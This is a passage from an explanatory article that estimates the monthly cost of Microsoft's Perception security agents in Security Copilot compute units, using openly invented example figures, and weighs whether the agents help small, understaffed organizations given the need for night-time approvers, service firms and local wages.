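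Reserving capacity all day is expensive. Lundy, in *Microsoft Copilot Cyber updates will be costly*, used Microsoft's calculator to estimate the cost of Security Copilot for 50 users. The result was 32 SCUs an hour, or $93,440 a month. That is 32 × $4 × 730, the average number of hours in a month, so it includes every night and weekend. Reserving the same 32 units for only 176 working hours a month would cost $22,528.

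Microsoft prices the two products separately, and the $93,440 in Lundy's post is not Perception's price, although the post is about Perception's launch.

For the same reason, the SCUs included with some Microsoft 365 subscriptions may not cover Perception. According to Lundy, customers on the expensive E5 and E7 plans get 400 Security Copilot SCUs a month for every 1,000 licenses. At 32 SCUs an hour, that allowance would last twelve and a half hours.

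### A monthly bill for Perception

Without a public rate, a buyer can use this formula:

Monthly cost = price per SCU × total SCUs used

The total is the number of times each agent or playbook runs multiplied by the SCUs it uses per run. The example below reuses the invented company from the triage example and assumes that the 800 alerts the agent triaged there, of which it flagged about 47, are a month's work. The SCUs per run are guesses.

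| Task | Runs a month | SCUs per run | Total SCUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage an alert | 800 | 0.2 | 160 |
| Investigate a flagged alert | 47 | 4 | 188 |
| Run a playbook on a new threat | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | | | 388 |

The bill would be $2,328 a month at Security Copilot's $6 rate, the closest published equivalent to pay-as-you-go, and $1,552 at $4. If triage used one SCU per alert instead of 0.2, the total at $6 would rise to $6,168, so a buyer needs real usage figures far more than an exact unit price.

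In this example, the Triage Agent's mistakes also add to the cost. About 40 of the 47 investigations concern harmless alerts. If the agent wrongly flagged 1% of harmless alerts instead of 5%, the company would need 16 investigations and save $744 a month.

A badly written detection rule that produced 30 extra false alerts a day would add $1,080 a month in triage costs, raising the bill by almost half. An attacker could cause a similar increase by setting off hundreds of harmless alerts, perhaps to exhaust the budget before the real attack.

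Montenegro wondered whether bills would stay predictable once teams ran the agents at scale, or whether "sticker shock" would slow adoption. Many buyers at least have some experience to draw on, since roughly half of the enterprises in a January survey Montenegro cited were already buying or testing Security Copilot.

Forrester warned that an agent without well-organized data will spend time and money looking for it. This could make Perception more expensive for the organizations Varma has in mind, since firms with few IT staff are less likely to keep their data organized.

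### Does it help an organization short of money and staff?

The preview could help most where at least one trained person has too much to do. The company in the example above would save about 50 hours a month if an analyst would have spent two minutes on each of the 800 alerts and the agent saved 30 minutes on each investigation, as Insight Enterprises reported in its one case. Triage and investigation cost $2,088 at the $6 rate, or roughly $42 for each hour saved, before counting the time people spend checking the results.

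Whether $42 is a good price depends on local wages. Microsoft calculates Security Copilot's prices in US dollars. If it does the same for Perception, a South African company would pay about as much as an American one to replace an hour of work, though that hour probably costs less in South Africa. The bill in rand would also rise by about 11% if the rand lost 10% of its value against the dollar.

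If a company can't find an analyst at any salary, its alternative to Perception may be that nobody reads the alerts, so wages are the wrong comparison. Perception could then be worth far more than $42 an hour, provided somebody acts on what the agents find.

That condition is the main difficulty, because someone may have to approve the response at night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and more to cover leave. Varma is right that small companies need protection around the clock, but if a company's only analyst goes home at five, even a very good report would go unread until the next morning.

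Someone also has to set the agents' permissions, connect the data and decide who may approve what. According to Tredger, Microsoft says the technology needs workforce training, security-focused processes and organizational readiness. An understaffed organization is likely to be short of these too.

Hiring a service firm is probably the most practical answer for a small company. One approver on a night shift can cover many customers, and the firm can spread the cost of training across all of them. However, CRN reported that these firms can't hire security staff fast enough either. Scott Woodgate of Microsoft told CRN that Perception could raise the firms' profit margins, so customers probably won't get all of the savings. Customers may want to ask whether the firm charges a fixed monthly fee or passes on the usage bill, because a fixed fee would protect them from a higher bill in a month with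 many false alarms.

A company that can't afford Perception or a service firm can still start with basic security practices, such as staff training and phishing tests. Kelly Yeh, who runs a Microsoft partner company in Virginia, told CRN that clients who can show insurers proof of both may pay lower premiums.
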